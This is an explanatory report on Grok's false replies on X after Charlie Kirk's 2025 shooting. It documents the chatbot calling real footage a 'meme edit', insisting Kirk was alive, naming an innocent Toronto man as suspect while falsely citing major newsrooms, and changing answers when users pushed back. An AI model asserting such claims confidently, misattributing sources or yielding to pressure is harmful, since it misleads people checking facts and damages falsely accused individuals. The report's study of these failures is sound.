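# Grok's false claims about the shooting of Charlie Kirk, September 2025

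## How did a chatbot come to check the news on X?

On 10 September 2025 a gunman killed the US activist Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University, and people who asked the chatbot Grok about footage of the shooting got false answers. Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, xAI, develops Grok and runs it inside X, his social network (formerly Twitter). By then, users who doubted a post could reply "@grok is this true?" and would usually get a public answer.

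xAI launched Grok in November 2023 and opened it to people without a paid subscription in December 2024, according to *Fact check* (2025), by the German broadcaster DW. The company has since merged with Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, and changed its name twice. It became SpaceXAI in July 2026, as Moon reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026), and in October Musk announced a further change to SpaceXSI, according to Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*.

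### From a question to a public reply

Grok runs on a large language model, a program that learns statistical patterns from a vast amount of text and writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. It has no store of facts to consult. It also has no built-in way to test whether what it writes is true, as the Irish broadcaster RTÉ points out in *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*.

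A chatbot's training text stops at some date, so the model alone has no information about an event from the past hour. With live search, the chatbot fetches current web pages or posts and bases its answer on them. According to X's help page, Grok can decide for each question whether to search public posts on X and the wider web. The company describes Grok there as a witty assistant with "a rebellious streak" and warns that it "may confidently provide factually incorrect information".

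At first people used Grok in a private chat window. In March 2025 it began to answer posts on X that tagged it, as the German technology site heise reported on 7 March in *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X*. According to Grok's replies, users could continue the conversation without tagging it again, but heise tried this and got no answer.

To question Grok on X, a user replies to someone else's post with "@grok" and a question. The @grok account then answers in the same thread, often in under 450 characters, according to the US fact-checking outlet PolitiFact. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, describe the wait as typically "a matter of seconds". Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, measured a median wait of 2.68 minutes in the feature's first three months, which is still far quicker than human fact-checkers.

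X also has a button on each post that opens a private chat with Grok. Most other platforms offer their assistants only in private chats, as Meta does on Instagram. When a user tags Grok in a thread, its reply appears there and becomes part of the argument. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues studied 41,735 tagged exchanges from 15 August to 17 November 2025, a period that includes the shooting. They found people quoting Grok's earlier posts to win a point, and arguing with Grok after it had agreed with their opponent. Some asked it whether rumours were true, such as one that Donald Trump had died in office, or whether a picture was AI-generated.

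Mei and colleagues counted more than 7.1 million posts tagging Grok in the last seven days of August 2025. That week was unusually busy, as the average over the whole three months was about 23,000 posts an hour, or just under four million a week. Grok answered roughly 62% of the posts that tagged it.

### What else could a doubtful reader turn to?

Professional fact-checking had been shrinking. After Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, he laid off much of its Trust and Safety team, which dealt with harmful and deceptive content, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Get Noted* (2025). In January 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, ended its partnership with outside fact-checkers in the United States. That programme had never covered X, but ending it took money from the organisations whose articles people and chatbots find when they search.

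The retreat was partial. Meta renewed many of its contracts outside the United States to the end of 2026, often for much less money, according to Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception. Duke University's Reporters' Lab, which counts fact-checking projects worldwide, found in its *2026 census* (2026) that the number had fallen by only about 4% in a year. But three-quarters of the more than 100 fact-checkers who answered an industry survey described themselves as financially vulnerable or in crisis, and over a third had cut staff the year before.

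X relies instead on volunteers, through a system called Community Notes. A contributor who thinks a post needs context writes a short note, and other contributors rate it. X displays the note under the post only if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful, and X's staff cannot edit it. The scoring program uses ratings of earlier notes to identify contributors who tend to disagree, so a note that only one side finds helpful stays hidden. Such agreement takes time and often never forms.

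Contributors must label a post either "potentially misleading" or "not misleading". Under a less familiar rule that matters more for genuine footage, X displays only notes of the first kind, as Wack and Warren explain. If someone writes a note saying that a doubted video is real, other raters will see it but ordinary readers will not, however many contributors agree. X says in its documentation that it plans to change this. Meanwhile, a user who wonders whether a real video is fake can at least get an answer by asking Grok.

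### Who asks Grok, and who reads the replies?

Bobek and colleagues, at the University of Giessen in Germany, give the most detailed account of the early months. They took a random sample of Grok's replies from between 7 March and 28 May 2025 and traced each one back to the user's question and the post it was about. This left 169,137 complete pairs of prompt and reply, concerning 69,157 different posts. They then used another language model, Google's Gemma 3, to sort the prompts by purpose.

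| Purpose of the prompt | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Information ("Who is in this picture?") | 36.6% |
| Verification ("Is this true?") | 17.8% |
| Debate ("Who is right?") | 12.5% |
| Humour | 9.9% |
| Explaining or translating a post | 4.4% |

These shares are approximate. Two research assistants labelled 500 of the pairs by hand, and the model's balanced accuracy against their labels, averaged over the categories, was about 77%. Requests for information are also hard to separate from requests for verification, because someone who asks where a clip was filmed may well be trying to find out whether it is genuine. Together the two purposes cover 54.4% of prompts. Mei and colleagues, whose categories can overlap, put fact-checking at 21.7% that autumn, so it was a substantial minority use in both studies.

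People seem to use Grok more for fact-checking when a big story breaks. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which investigates online disinformation, collected about 450,000 of Grok's posts from four days in June 2025, when Israel and Iran were exchanging strikes. Nearly 130,000 of them concerned the conflict, and close to half of those dealt with misinformation and verification, according to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*. The lab sorted Grok's answers by topic, while Bobek and colleagues sorted users' questions by purpose, so the percentages aren't exactly comparable, but the gap between them is wide.

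In the Giessen sample, 76.8% of users tagged Grok only once, and just 1.46% did so five times or more. One-time users asked for verification somewhat more often than repeat users did (20.2% of their prompts against 15%), while repeat users were more interested in debate. Bobek and colleagues caution that the feature was new when they collected the data, and that some of this may be people trying it out. Still, this means that many of those asking "is this true?" had little experience of how often the answers were wrong.

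Few others saw the answers. The median reply in the sample had 44 impressions (the number of times it appeared on someone's screen) and no likes, reposts or replies. Mei and colleagues found a median of 20 views after 48 hours, against 39,304 for the posts that had started the threads. The obvious reason is that most prompts came late in existing threads, when most readers had moved on. In the Giessen data, four in five prompts were replies inside an existing thread, and the median prompt came more than five hours after the thread began.

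A wrong answer from Grok can still do harm. The average in Mei and colleagues' data was 147 views, seven times the median, so a few replies were seen far more often than the rest. Even if each reply has a tiny audience, a viral post can attract hundreds of them. Under one AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, which had more than 6.8 million views, the Digital Forensic Research Lab counted 353 tags of Grok and 312 replies from it.

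### Grok and Community Notes side by side

The Giessen researchers then looked up every questioned post in X's public Community Notes data and found little overlap. Users had requested a note on 11.2% of the posts, and contributors had written at least one on 4.9%. Raters found 18.8% of the 8,018 notes helpful enough to display. Posts that people had asked Grok to verify were more likely than the rest to get a displayed note, but only 2.23% did. For nearly all of the others, Grok's reply was the only check that X itself provided.

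Much of Grok's appeal here is its speed. Among posts that received notes, the first note appeared a median of 10 hours after the post, and the first one rated helpful came at 21 hours. In 85.7% of the cases where a correction eventually appeared, someone had already asked Grok. But after the researchers controlled for how much attention a post was getting, the number of times people tagged Grok under it did not predict whether it would get a helpful note. Bobek and colleagues interpret this as two systems running in parallel, with note writers largely ignoring Grok's replies.

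Grok sometimes draws on Community Notes. Under the airport video, it began citing a note within about a minute of the earliest screenshot that shows one, and it used the note 67 times as evidence that the footage was fake. Live search worked as it should in this case, but it depended on a volunteer having already written the note. Bobek and colleagues established who gets an early answer from Grok, but they did not measure whether its replies were correct.

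### Promotion

The Digital Forensic Research Lab said in June 2025 that Grok was not primarily a fact-checking tool but that users had made it into one. Usage data gives this some support. Indicator reported, from a working paper by the researchers Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand, that "Is this true" was the most common message people sent to Grok in its first six months of tagging. The three researchers have since counted more than 1.5 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and a rival chatbot, Perplexity. "Is this true" also became a running joke well beyond X.

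The company also promoted Grok. Musk has marketed it as a "maximum truth-seeking AI", a phrase Landymore quotes in *Elon Musk Just Made a Small Change That Speaks Volumes*. On 27 August 2025, two weeks before the shooting, the Grok account posted a marketing video that drew more than 78 million views. Use of the tag jumped between that day and 1 September, and Mei and colleagues think the video may be the reason.

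Musk gave his plainest endorsement on 5 March 2026, days after the United States and Israel had begun striking Iran, when he told people to use Grok to "fact check and ask questions about any post". By RTÉ's count, mentions of Grok had already risen from a daily average of 1.27 million to 1.8 million on the first day of the war. The remark came too late to have sent anyone to Grok on the day Kirk died, but it shows that X's owner was still recommending the chatbot for fact-checking six months later, during another fast-moving story. On 11 March, Mantzarlis (2026) wrote in *Who gets Grokked the most?* that tens of thousands of X users were asking Grok for a fact-check each day, and called the habit "a particularly bad idea during breaking news events".

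### Who can still ask?

One day later, X took the feature away from most of its users. From 12 March 2026, only paying subscribers could summon Grok inside a thread, according to Pluboard's *X puts ‘Ask Grok’ AI replies behind paywall for premium users* (2026). Landymore guessed that X wanted to cut costs or rein in the chatbot.

Access had been looser in 2025. The Digital Forensic Research Lab says tagging Grok was free from March of that year. Mei and colleagues say it opened to all users in early August, with tighter, undisclosed limits for those who didn't pay. By either account, people without a subscription could tag Grok when news of the shooting in Utah broke.

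The full paywall did not last. In the most recent description of the rule, dated 14 October 2026, Wack and Warren report that only Premium subscribers get replies "at times of high demand", which implies that other users can get them when demand is lower. SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026), published two days earlier, announced new plans with limited daily use of Grok for free accounts and more for those paying $8 a month or above. It contains no separate rule for tagged replies. Demand presumably peaks when a major story breaks, so non-paying users are least likely to get a reply then.

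## What did Grok say about the shooting, and who documented it?

Kirk, the 31-year-old co-founder of the conservative student group Turning Point USA, was answering a question about gun violence when a bullet hit him in the neck. Video spread on X almost at once, and that same day Grok told users that the video was a joke. The reporter Kate Conger pointed out the replies in a post that afternoon. Her post opens *Grok says that videos of Charlie Kirk being shot are memes* (2025), a small collection of Grok's replies on the blog Super Punch. Over the next two days, newsrooms and fact-checkers found many more examples.

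### Wednesday 10 September: "a meme edit"

Engadget's *Grok claimed the Charlie Kirk assassination video was a 'meme edit'* describes the best-known exchange. Soon after videos of the shooting began to circulate, a user tagged Grok and asked whether Kirk could have survived. Grok answered as if the clip came from a comedy show, writing that Kirk "takes the roast in stride with a laugh" and "survives this one easily".

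Another user replied "wtf are you talking about" and pointed out that the bullet had struck Kirk in the neck. Grok then falsely called the footage "a meme video with edited effects" and "not a real event". Futurism, a technology site, quotes another line from this reply, "Charlie Kirk is fine; he handles roasts like a pro." When someone else objected, Grok repeated the false claim, calling the video "a meme edit" of Kirk debating, with effects that made him look shot "for comedic effect". It added, "No actual harm; he's fine and active as ever."

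One user asked Grok why the FBI would confirm the death if it wasn't true, and whether the agency was protecting Donald Trump over his ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Primetimer's *Did Grok claim Charlie Kirk death was a hoax?* reports that Grok rejected both the cover-up theory and the killing, writing that Kirk was "alive and well" and that there was no FBI involvement. In other threads, Grok described the video as "exaggerated for laughs" or as satire from "a sarcasm account".

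Reuters, in *Rumors, misinformation about Charlie Kirk killing rampant on social media* (2025), found that Grok had also labelled a screenshot of Turning Point USA's real statement on the death as apparently "fake". In a reply quoted by Primetimer, Grok said that searches of Trump's accounts and official sites had turned up no announcement of the death. Trump did announce the death on Truth Social, his own network.

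In the strangest reply, Grok correctly wrote that several news outlets and Trump had confirmed Kirk's death, but it still used the word "meme" and the phrase "satirical commentary on reactions to political violence". Engadget quotes only fragments, so those words may have referred to the post Grok was replying to rather than to the death. Even then, the answer was confusing for someone who wanted to know whether Kirk was dead.

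### The retired banker in Toronto

In other threads that Wednesday, Grok accepted that there had been a shooting and named the wrong man as the suspect.

Police had led George Zinn, a bald, older local man known for disrupting events, away from the scene in front of cameras. PolitiFact's *Fact-checking false claims about shooter's identity in Charlie Kirk shooting* (Abels, Tuquero and Briceño, 2025) reported that officers soon established he was not the gunman, released him and charged him with obstruction. By then, people on X were sharing a photo of a different bald man, Michael Mallinson, and calling him a registered Democrat from Utah.

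The New York Times interviewed Mallinson, a 77-year-old retired banker who was at home in Toronto, the same day. The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted the article as *Canadian man falsely named as Charlie Kirk’s shooter on social media* (2025). The Times traced the rumour to an X account called Fox 11 Reno, which was unconnected to the city's Fox television affiliate. Until late 2024 the account had used another name and posted only in Spanish. It was apparently meant to draw readers, and so advertising money, to a phony news site. Sinclair, which owns the real station, said the account was "impersonating the station" and that the company was trying to get it shut down.

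Other users repeated the claim and gave "Fox" as their source. One of their posts drew nearly 3 million views. Abels and colleagues found another post, with more than 992,000 views, that attributed the story to Fox News.

Some people asked Grok whether the claim about Mallinson was true. NewsGuard, a US company that rates news sources and tests chatbots, documented one answer in *After Kirk Assassination, AI ‘Fact Checks’ Spread False Claims* (2025). Citing "verified reports from CNN, NYT, and Fox News", Grok called Mallinson "the alleged suspect" and said that the picture appeared to show him at the scene. None of the three had reported this. The mention of Fox can be traced to posts circulating at the time, but nobody has found a source for the mentions of CNN or the Times. Naming three large newsrooms could have persuaded readers who had doubted an anonymous post.

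The Times quotes another reply in which Grok wrote that Mallinson "was apprehended at the scene". Whether Grok repeated the rumour depended on when and how users asked. On 10 September it told one user that the claim was "unverified and disputed" and that the authorities had named nobody, according to Super Punch. Reuters noted that Grok later described Mallinson as "falsely accused".

CBS News identified 10 posts in which Grok named the wrong suspect before the authorities released a name, but did not say how many were about Mallinson. Grok eventually posted that it had made a mistake, but by then Mallinson's name and face had spread widely on X.

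Lead Stories, a fact-checking site, debunked the claim about Mallinson on 10 September, the day of the shooting. Its co-founder, Maarten Schenk, compared the photos and saw that the man police had led away had a distinctive dimple in his chin, while Mallinson did not. Schenk also found a LinkedIn profile with the same name and a similar picture, which gave its owner's location as Toronto.

Mallinson learned of this when his daughter rang and begged him to delete his social media accounts. Strangers called him a "savage" and abused his daughter too, he told the Canadian Press in an interview CHCH published as *Toronto man fights fake news that he shot U.S. influencer Charlie Kirk*. He deleted the accounts and lost touch with people around the world whom he knew through his voluntary work for patients with a chronic form of arthritis. He reported the matter to the police and told the Times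 that he might sue if it continued. A day later, posts with his face were still up. People started the rumour and spread it to millions, and Grok confirmed it to some of those who checked. No outlet has connected any particular message Mallinson received to a reply from Grok.

### Thursday 11 September: alive again, and a new face for the suspect

Engadget and Futurism differ on whether Grok had corrected itself by the next morning. Engadget reported that by Thursday Grok seemed to accept that Kirk was dead, although it still mentioned a "meme video" that it called "unrelated". Futurism also saw a correction, in which Grok said that official statements had confirmed the death, but reported that Grok had reversed it by Thursday morning. Grok wrote, "Charlie Kirk is alive and active as of today", and said it had found no credible reports of his death or of a posthumous Medal of Freedom from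 Trump. It said it would update "if new info emerges".

Both accounts can be true, because each site quoted only a handful of posts and Grok writes a separate reply for each user, so a correction in one thread does not guarantee a correct answer in the next. Grok's replies improved somewhat on Thursday, but the errors were not fully corrected. CBS News searched more widely and found a dozen instances of Grok saying, the day after the killing, that Kirk was alive, which supports Futurism on the main point. In other replies, Grok gave a false date for the assassination, called the FBI's reward offer a "hoax", or said that reports of the death "remain conflicting" after officials had confirmed it.

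That morning the FBI published two grainy security-camera pictures of a "person of interest" and asked for help identifying him. Users asked Grok to sharpen them. Such programs can't recover detail that the camera never captured, so they fill in plausible detail instead. PolitiFact's *Image altered by AI led to false claims about shooter* describes the results as pictures of a different person. Grok turned the flag and eagle on the man's shirt into a white patch with random shapes and changed his sunglasses. When one user asked for better quality, it produced a lookalike of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro.

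The Washington County Sheriff's Office in Utah posted one of these pictures, which had a Grok watermark, on Facebook as a "much clearer image of the suspect". FOX 13 News' *Stop sharing fake, AI-generated photos of Charlie Kirk shooting suspect* pointed out that the man in it wore a watch that is in none of the FBI's photos. People shared the post more than 1,000 times. The sheriff's office later added a note saying that the image appeared to be AI-enhanced, but refused to delete the post, saying government agencies are discouraged from doing so. Jim Bueermann, a former police chief who runs a centre on policing and AI, told FOX 13 that such pictures hamper an investigation because they lead people to look for somebody else.

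An X account called @ProjectConstitu also posted a crisp video of the "person of interest" under the word "BREAKING", with the FBI's phone number. When commenters challenged it, the account admitted that the video was AI-made and explained how it had used Grok. Lead Stories noted that the figure had a rounder face than the man in the FBI's pictures, and that his footsteps sounded like boots, while the real man seemed to be wearing sneakers.

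### Friday 12 September: the accused man's politics

On Friday morning Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, announced that the man in custody was Tyler Robinson, then 22. Robinson had surrendered the day before, after his parents recognised him in the FBI's original, blurry photographs, according to *Charlie Kirk update* (Miller, 2026).

After Robinson's arrest, the altered images led people to conclude that the FBI had arrested the wrong man. They compared the AI-generated face with his police photograph and saw that the chin, mouth and nose were different. DW found that many of them had mistaken the AI image for the FBI's own. Its fact-checkers also made a similar fake with ChatGPT, so Grok was not the only tool that could produce one.

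When users asked about Robinson's politics, Grok gave conflicting answers. CBS News found that Grok called him a registered Republican in one post and a nonpartisan voter in others. Utah's voter records show no party affiliation for him. In *AI chatbots share blame for confusion in wake of Charlie Kirk shooting*, the conservative US outlet The Blaze describes a conversation in which Grok first said Robinson opposed Trump's MAGA movement. After the user suggested that Robinson's social media posts indicated the opposite, Grok called him a registered Republican who had donated to Trump. About an hour later, it told another user that he had no known political affiliation.

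Robinson has pleaded not guilty to aggravated murder and remains in jail without bail, awaiting trial. Putterman (2026) reported in *Charlie Kirk's assassination, one year later* that on 1 September 2026 a judge found enough evidence to try him and allowed prosecutors to seek the death penalty. Jury selection is due to begin on 21 June 2028.

### Perplexity, Google and the companies' answers

Perplexity, an AI search company, ran its own bot on X, which made some mistakes very similar to Grok's. Under a video of someone condemning the killing, it wrote that the speaker was discussing a "hypothetical scenario" because Kirk was "still alive". It also called a real White House graphic about the death "fabricated". In a third case, the bot first said correctly that Kirk was dead, but when a user asked it to explain how gun reform could have saved his life, it replied that its earlier statement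 about his death was misinformation. Mashable described that reversal on 11 September, in an article that also exists as Creative Collaboration's *Charlie Kirk’s death shows limits of AI chatbots for breaking news* (2025).

Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary above some search results, made a different kind of error. It added false details to the story without denying that Kirk had been killed. One summary included the claim that Kirk had been on Myrotvorets, a Ukrainian website that lists perceived enemies of the country. NewsGuard did not find him when it searched the site, but pro-Kremlin accounts were already using Google's summary as proof. Late on Thursday, another Overview identified Hunter Kozak, the last person to ask Kirk a question, as the FBI's person of interest. Grok made a similar mistake about Mallinson, but Kozak had actually been at the event. When CBS News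 repeated the search on Friday morning, the claim no longer appeared.

A Google spokesperson told NewsGuard that the Myrotvorets summary "violated our policies" and that the company was acting on it, but said the vast majority of searches on the topic gave accurate answers. In Kozak's case, Google said its systems might have misread web pages or missed some context.

Perplexity responded more defensively, telling reporters that it "never claims to be 100% accurate" and asking Mashable not to confuse the bot with the company's main account. Another spokesperson told CBS News that the bot lacked recent improvements to Perplexity's technology. The company then removed the bot from X, the most drastic step any of the three firms took.

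X did not answer questions from NewsGuard, CBS News, the Times or The Blaze, and xAI did not immediately reply to Reuters or Engadget. Some of Grok's posts about Mallinson seem to have disappeared by Thursday, but the ones saying Kirk had survived were still up when Futurism published its article.

### The footage was real

Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who specialises in manipulated images, examined several of the videos with colleagues and found "no evidence of manipulation or tampering" in those clips. He had also seen some AI-generated videos in circulation, according to Agence France-Presse (AFP), in *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination*. Hundreds of people had watched the shooting and reporters at the scene confirmed it, so the evidence that it happened did not depend on his analysis.

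Even so, conspiracy-minded accounts claimed that the video was AI-made and the whole event staged. As convincing fakes become common, people can more easily dismiss a real recording that embarrasses or contradicts them as fake. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend. Farid likewise said that fake content can "muddy the waters" and cast doubt on legitimate content.

Grok's replies don't quite fit this description, because Grok called the footage edited comedy, not AI-generated video, and no liar stood to gain. But the result was the same for someone who had asked in good faith, since Grok confidently told them that a real recording of a death was fake.

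That week, Grok also said at first that a genuine video of Trump could be fake. EBU Spotlight's *Trump video glitch triggers deepfake claims and health concerns* reports that Grok corrected its answer after Farid published an analysis. The new answer cited Farid and attributed the oddities in the video to morph cuts, an editing technique that smooths the join between two clips.

### How much did anyone count?

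Two public registers list the episode, but neither adds new evidence. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1205* relies only on NewsGuard's report, and it repeats part of the rumour by calling Mallinson a "Utah Democrat". A monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, collects news stories automatically and classed the false replies as an AI incident. Of the 12 articles listed under OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation After Charlie Kirk Assassination*, six carry AFP's headline or a nearly identical one, and two are the same Mashable piece. The altered photos have a separate entry, OECD's *AI-Generated Images Spread Misinformation in Kirk Murder Investigation* (2025). A few newsrooms and NewsGuard made the original finding, and much of the later coverage repeats their examples.

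Those newsrooms counted only the false posts they came across, and deletions may have hidden others, so ten wrong suspects and a dozen claims that Kirk was alive are minimums. Nobody has published the total number of replies that Grok gave about the shooting, so nobody can calculate an error rate. The total was probably large, since Mei and colleagues' averages for that autumn imply about 340,000 replies a day on all subjects. Grok may have answered most questions about Kirk correctly, as it did in some of the posts that Super Punch saved, or it may have made hundreds of mistakes that no journalist saw.

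Little is known about Grok's audience either. The view counts in the coverage are for posts by people, such as the one about Mallinson with nearly 3 million views, not for Grok's replies, which typically reach few readers. The users who argued with Grok in the main exchange obviously weren't persuaded that Kirk was fine, but the altered photos did fool people. A sheriff's office presented one to the public as a better picture of the suspect, and other people used the invented face to argue that the police had the wrong man.

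## Why would Grok call a real video a meme?

No outlet has reported an explanation from xAI, so the causes proposed here are all inferred from Grok's replies, instructions that xAI has published, and similar mistakes during other news events.

xAI has explained Grok's errors before. On 8 July 2025, two months before the shooting, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes a statement in which xAI blamed three lines in Grok's instructions. xAI said its staff found the lines through "multiple ablations", which means removing parts of the instructions and comparing the answers. The same method might show why Grok called the Kirk video a meme, but nobody outside xAI has the exact instructions and search results behind each reply.

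### The instructions xAI gave Grok

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a chatbot receives with each question. xAI published several of Grok's in May 2025, and Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版,Chat、Search、DeepSearch 全功能通通带回家!* (2025), a post on a Chinese developer site, reproduces the one for the @grok account. Under this prompt, Grok based its reply on a "post analysis" it was given. If xAI still did this in September, the step that wrote "meme edit" may have used a written description of the video rather than the video itself.

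xAI told Grok in the same prompt to be "balanced and neutral" and to "express the uncertainty" if it was unsure. But it also told Grok to be "extremely skeptical", not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", and to treat the analysis as a first-pass internet search, adding, "The results are NOT your beliefs."

It is unclear how much of this still applied on 10 September. xAI changed Grok's instructions repeatedly that summer, including on 11 and 15 July, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. xAI's published prompts are also incomplete. Willison noticed that they had never included one of the lines xAI blamed for the July posts. The company, now listed as SpaceXAI on the code-sharing site GitHub, last updated its published prompts there on 18 November 2025.

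### Likely words and thin news

S. Shyam Sundar, who directs a centre for responsible AI at Penn State University, told CBS News that chatbots look for "the most likely next word or next passage" and neither check facts nor report from the scene. He said their answers depend on how likely the event seems, and "if there's enough out there that might question his death", a chatbot might pick up on some of that.

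Grok's first reply fits this account. Kirk was famous for arguing with students on camera, so most writing about viral clips of him was about debates, and almost none was about a killing. A model asked whether he could have survived might well respond with a line about a roast. But Sundar's explanation applies to everything a chatbot writes, including its correct answers, so it can't explain why Grok told some users that day that there had been a shooting and told others that there hadn't.

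Live search should compensate by supplying fresh text, but in the first hour there was little reliable text to find, and rumours were already spreading. The Mallinson case suggests that Grok could pick them up.

But a lack of news can't be the whole explanation, because Grok was again denying the death on Thursday morning, when the killing was the biggest story in the country. In one reply that Futurism quotes, it wrote that "major news outlets like Fox, CNN, and NYT show no such event". Either Grok had not searched, the search had failed, or it had disregarded the results, but we can't tell which from the reply.

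Grok's searches may also have returned its own false claims. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a paper on ideological bias in language models, reprints a prompt in which xAI told the Grok 4 chat assistant to reject any "inappropriate or vulgar prior interactions produced by Grok" among its search results. The company evidently expected searches to return Grok's old posts, at least in the private chat. The rule covered vulgar posts but not false ones, so a search on Thursday could have returned Wednesday's claims that the video was a meme, though nobody has shown that this happened.

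### What Grok could see of the video

Mei and colleagues describe Grok 4, the current version that autumn, as multimodal, meaning it could process images as well as text. The chat assistant had a video tool that displayed "interleaved frames and subtitles", according to *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), a copy of the assistant's prompt from that July. The model therefore received still pictures with text in between, and a handful of stills could easily miss a bullet's impact, which lasts a fraction of a second. The published prompts do not show whether the @grok account had the same tool.

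The "meme edit" exchange is consistent with Grok not having seen the clip clearly. In the replies that Engadget quotes, Grok did not mention a shot or "edited effects" until a user told it about the neck wound, and it may have been fitting the user's words into its earlier story.

Alex Mahadevan, who runs a media literacy project at the Poynter Institute, a US journalism school, explained the problem in Factnameh's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it for Iran War Content*. He said Grok guesses what a picture shows, partly from the words of the question, rather than examining it as a human investigator would.

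Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking outlet, gives an example from the 2026 war in Iran. When asked in English about an AI-generated video of many missiles falling, Grok called it real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel and supplied a date. In Arabic, it linked the same video to Gaza. Grok also misreads text in images. When users asked about a picture of a missile bearing the words "In memory of Epstein Island victims", it said the text read "Death to Israel".

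Poor vision would explain why Grok misunderstood the clip, but some of its errors didn't depend on a clip. The user who asked why the FBI would confirm Kirk's death had given Grok a strong hint in text, and Grok still answered that he was alive.

### Jokes and distrust of the press

Grok's replies about Kirk read like comedy, and xAI had at times told it to entertain. One instruction the company blamed in July was "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging". Another was to reflect the tone and context of the post. xAI concluded that these instructions had made the @grok account follow earlier posts in a thread when it should have answered responsibly. If people were joking under the video, a chatbot with such instructions would probably joke too.

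This theory has two problems. xAI said in July that it had deleted those lines, and nobody has shown that similar ones were in use in September. Perplexity's bot also made much the same error, and Perplexity doesn't market it as humorous. A humorous persona probably explains Grok's cheerful tone better than its denial of the death.

Grok's instructions to distrust the media are another possible cause. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 xAI told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". Such instructions can have large effects. The Decoder reported that the New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under successive versions of its prompt, and that by 11 July the answers to more than half had moved to the right.

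But Kirk's death was a fact, not a subjective viewpoint. Grok may have applied the instruction too broadly, because models don't "precisely understand their system prompts", as Patrick Hall of George Washington University said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). However, there is little sign of this in Grok's replies. It cited CNN, the Times and Fox as authorities both when it accused Mallinson and when it denied that Kirk was dead. It got their reporting wrong but did not argue that they were untrustworthy.

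### Guessing, then sticking to the guess

In the first minutes after the shooting, the best answer was that Kirk's condition was not yet known. Grok rarely gives that kind of answer. Wack and Warren studied 24,439 posts from early 2026 on which Grok had answered a request for verification, and found that it declined to judge only 2.1% of them and gave a mixed verdict on another 20%. NewsGuard has also found that chatbots now seldom decline to answer.

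Grok's answers often sound better supported than they are. In the same study, 30.4% named or linked to a source, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches.

Training may be partly responsible. According to OpenAI research cited by RTÉ, language models make things up because their training rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty. Grok does not always guess, though. In June 2025, users asked it about a rumour that Esmail Qaani, an Iranian general, was an Israeli agent who was safe in Israel. DFRLab examined more than 170 of the replies and found that Grok consistently said it could not verify the rumour.

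After Grok had called the Kirk video a meme, it repeated the claim to people who objected. A chatbot that considers a whole thread also considers its own earlier replies, so one wrong answer can lead to the next. But this can't explain Grok's first mistake, or why it made the same mistake in separate threads. Grok also often gives in to users instead of sticking to its answers. After the MechaHitler posts, Musk said it had been "too compliant to user prompts", PolitiFact reported. The Blaze described a conversation about Tyler Robinson's politics in which Grok changed its answer when the user pushed back.

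### The airport and Bondi Beach

Other news events allow a rough test of these explanations, because investigators could see some of the text available to Grok when it answered.

The AI-generated airport video from June 2025 is the best documented case. DFRLab found that before a Community Note appeared under the video, 31% of Grok's replies accepted that it showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. The figure is 34% if it includes replies that accepted the damage but placed it at another airport. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the destruction within the same minute. It also claimed to see the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" in the video, though the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

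Grok's accuracy improved once it could cite the note, although a few replies still called the footage real. Its earlier answers varied widely even though users asked similar questions about the same video. When no text settled the matter, the answer seems to have depended heavily on chance.

Accurate news reports did not always prevent mistakes. During the same war, Grok accepted another AI-generated video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, based on real CBS News, Newsweek and CNN reports that covered the strikes but not the video. In March 2026 it also misidentified a fire at Glasgow's Central Station as a blaze in Tel Aviv "consistent with reports" of Iranian missile debris. In both cases, real strikes made the false claim plausible. With Kirk, the reverse may have happened, and a real video looked fake because the event seemed very unlikely.

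Grok's answers about the attack at Bondi Beach in Sydney on 14 December 2025 show how easily someone can mislead it with false text. Two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah event, and a shopkeeper named Ahmed al Ahmed wrestled a gun from one of them. According to Information Age, an Australian technology publication, a user on X asked Grok for the hero's real name, and it correctly named Ahmed. A second user then gave it the contents of a fake article, and Grok instead credited "Edward Crabtree", who does not exist, and said he had been shot twice and was in line for a bravery medal.

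The article came from a website registered on the day of the attack. It included invented quotes from Crabtree's "hospital bed", according to The Sydney Morning Herald's *Fake hero, wrong suspect* (2025). Other users tried to feed Grok false information, with mixed success. Grok had named Ahmed correctly at first, but it then repeated the newer, more detailed false story, and even brought up Crabtree with someone who was asking about creating a children's book. It later gave Ahmed's name again and traced the false one to the new website.

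Grok also dismissed real footage from Bondi. It described a verified clip of Ahmed's struggle with the gunman as "an old viral video of a man climbing a palm tree", and suggested that it might be staged. This is the closest parallel to the "meme edit" replies, because Grok again described real violence as something harmless. It also said that another scene from the attack showed Cyclone Alfred, but when a user pressed it to look again, it said the footage was from Bondi. AFP, which reported both errors, asked xAI for comment and received the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies."

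### Minab and Tehran

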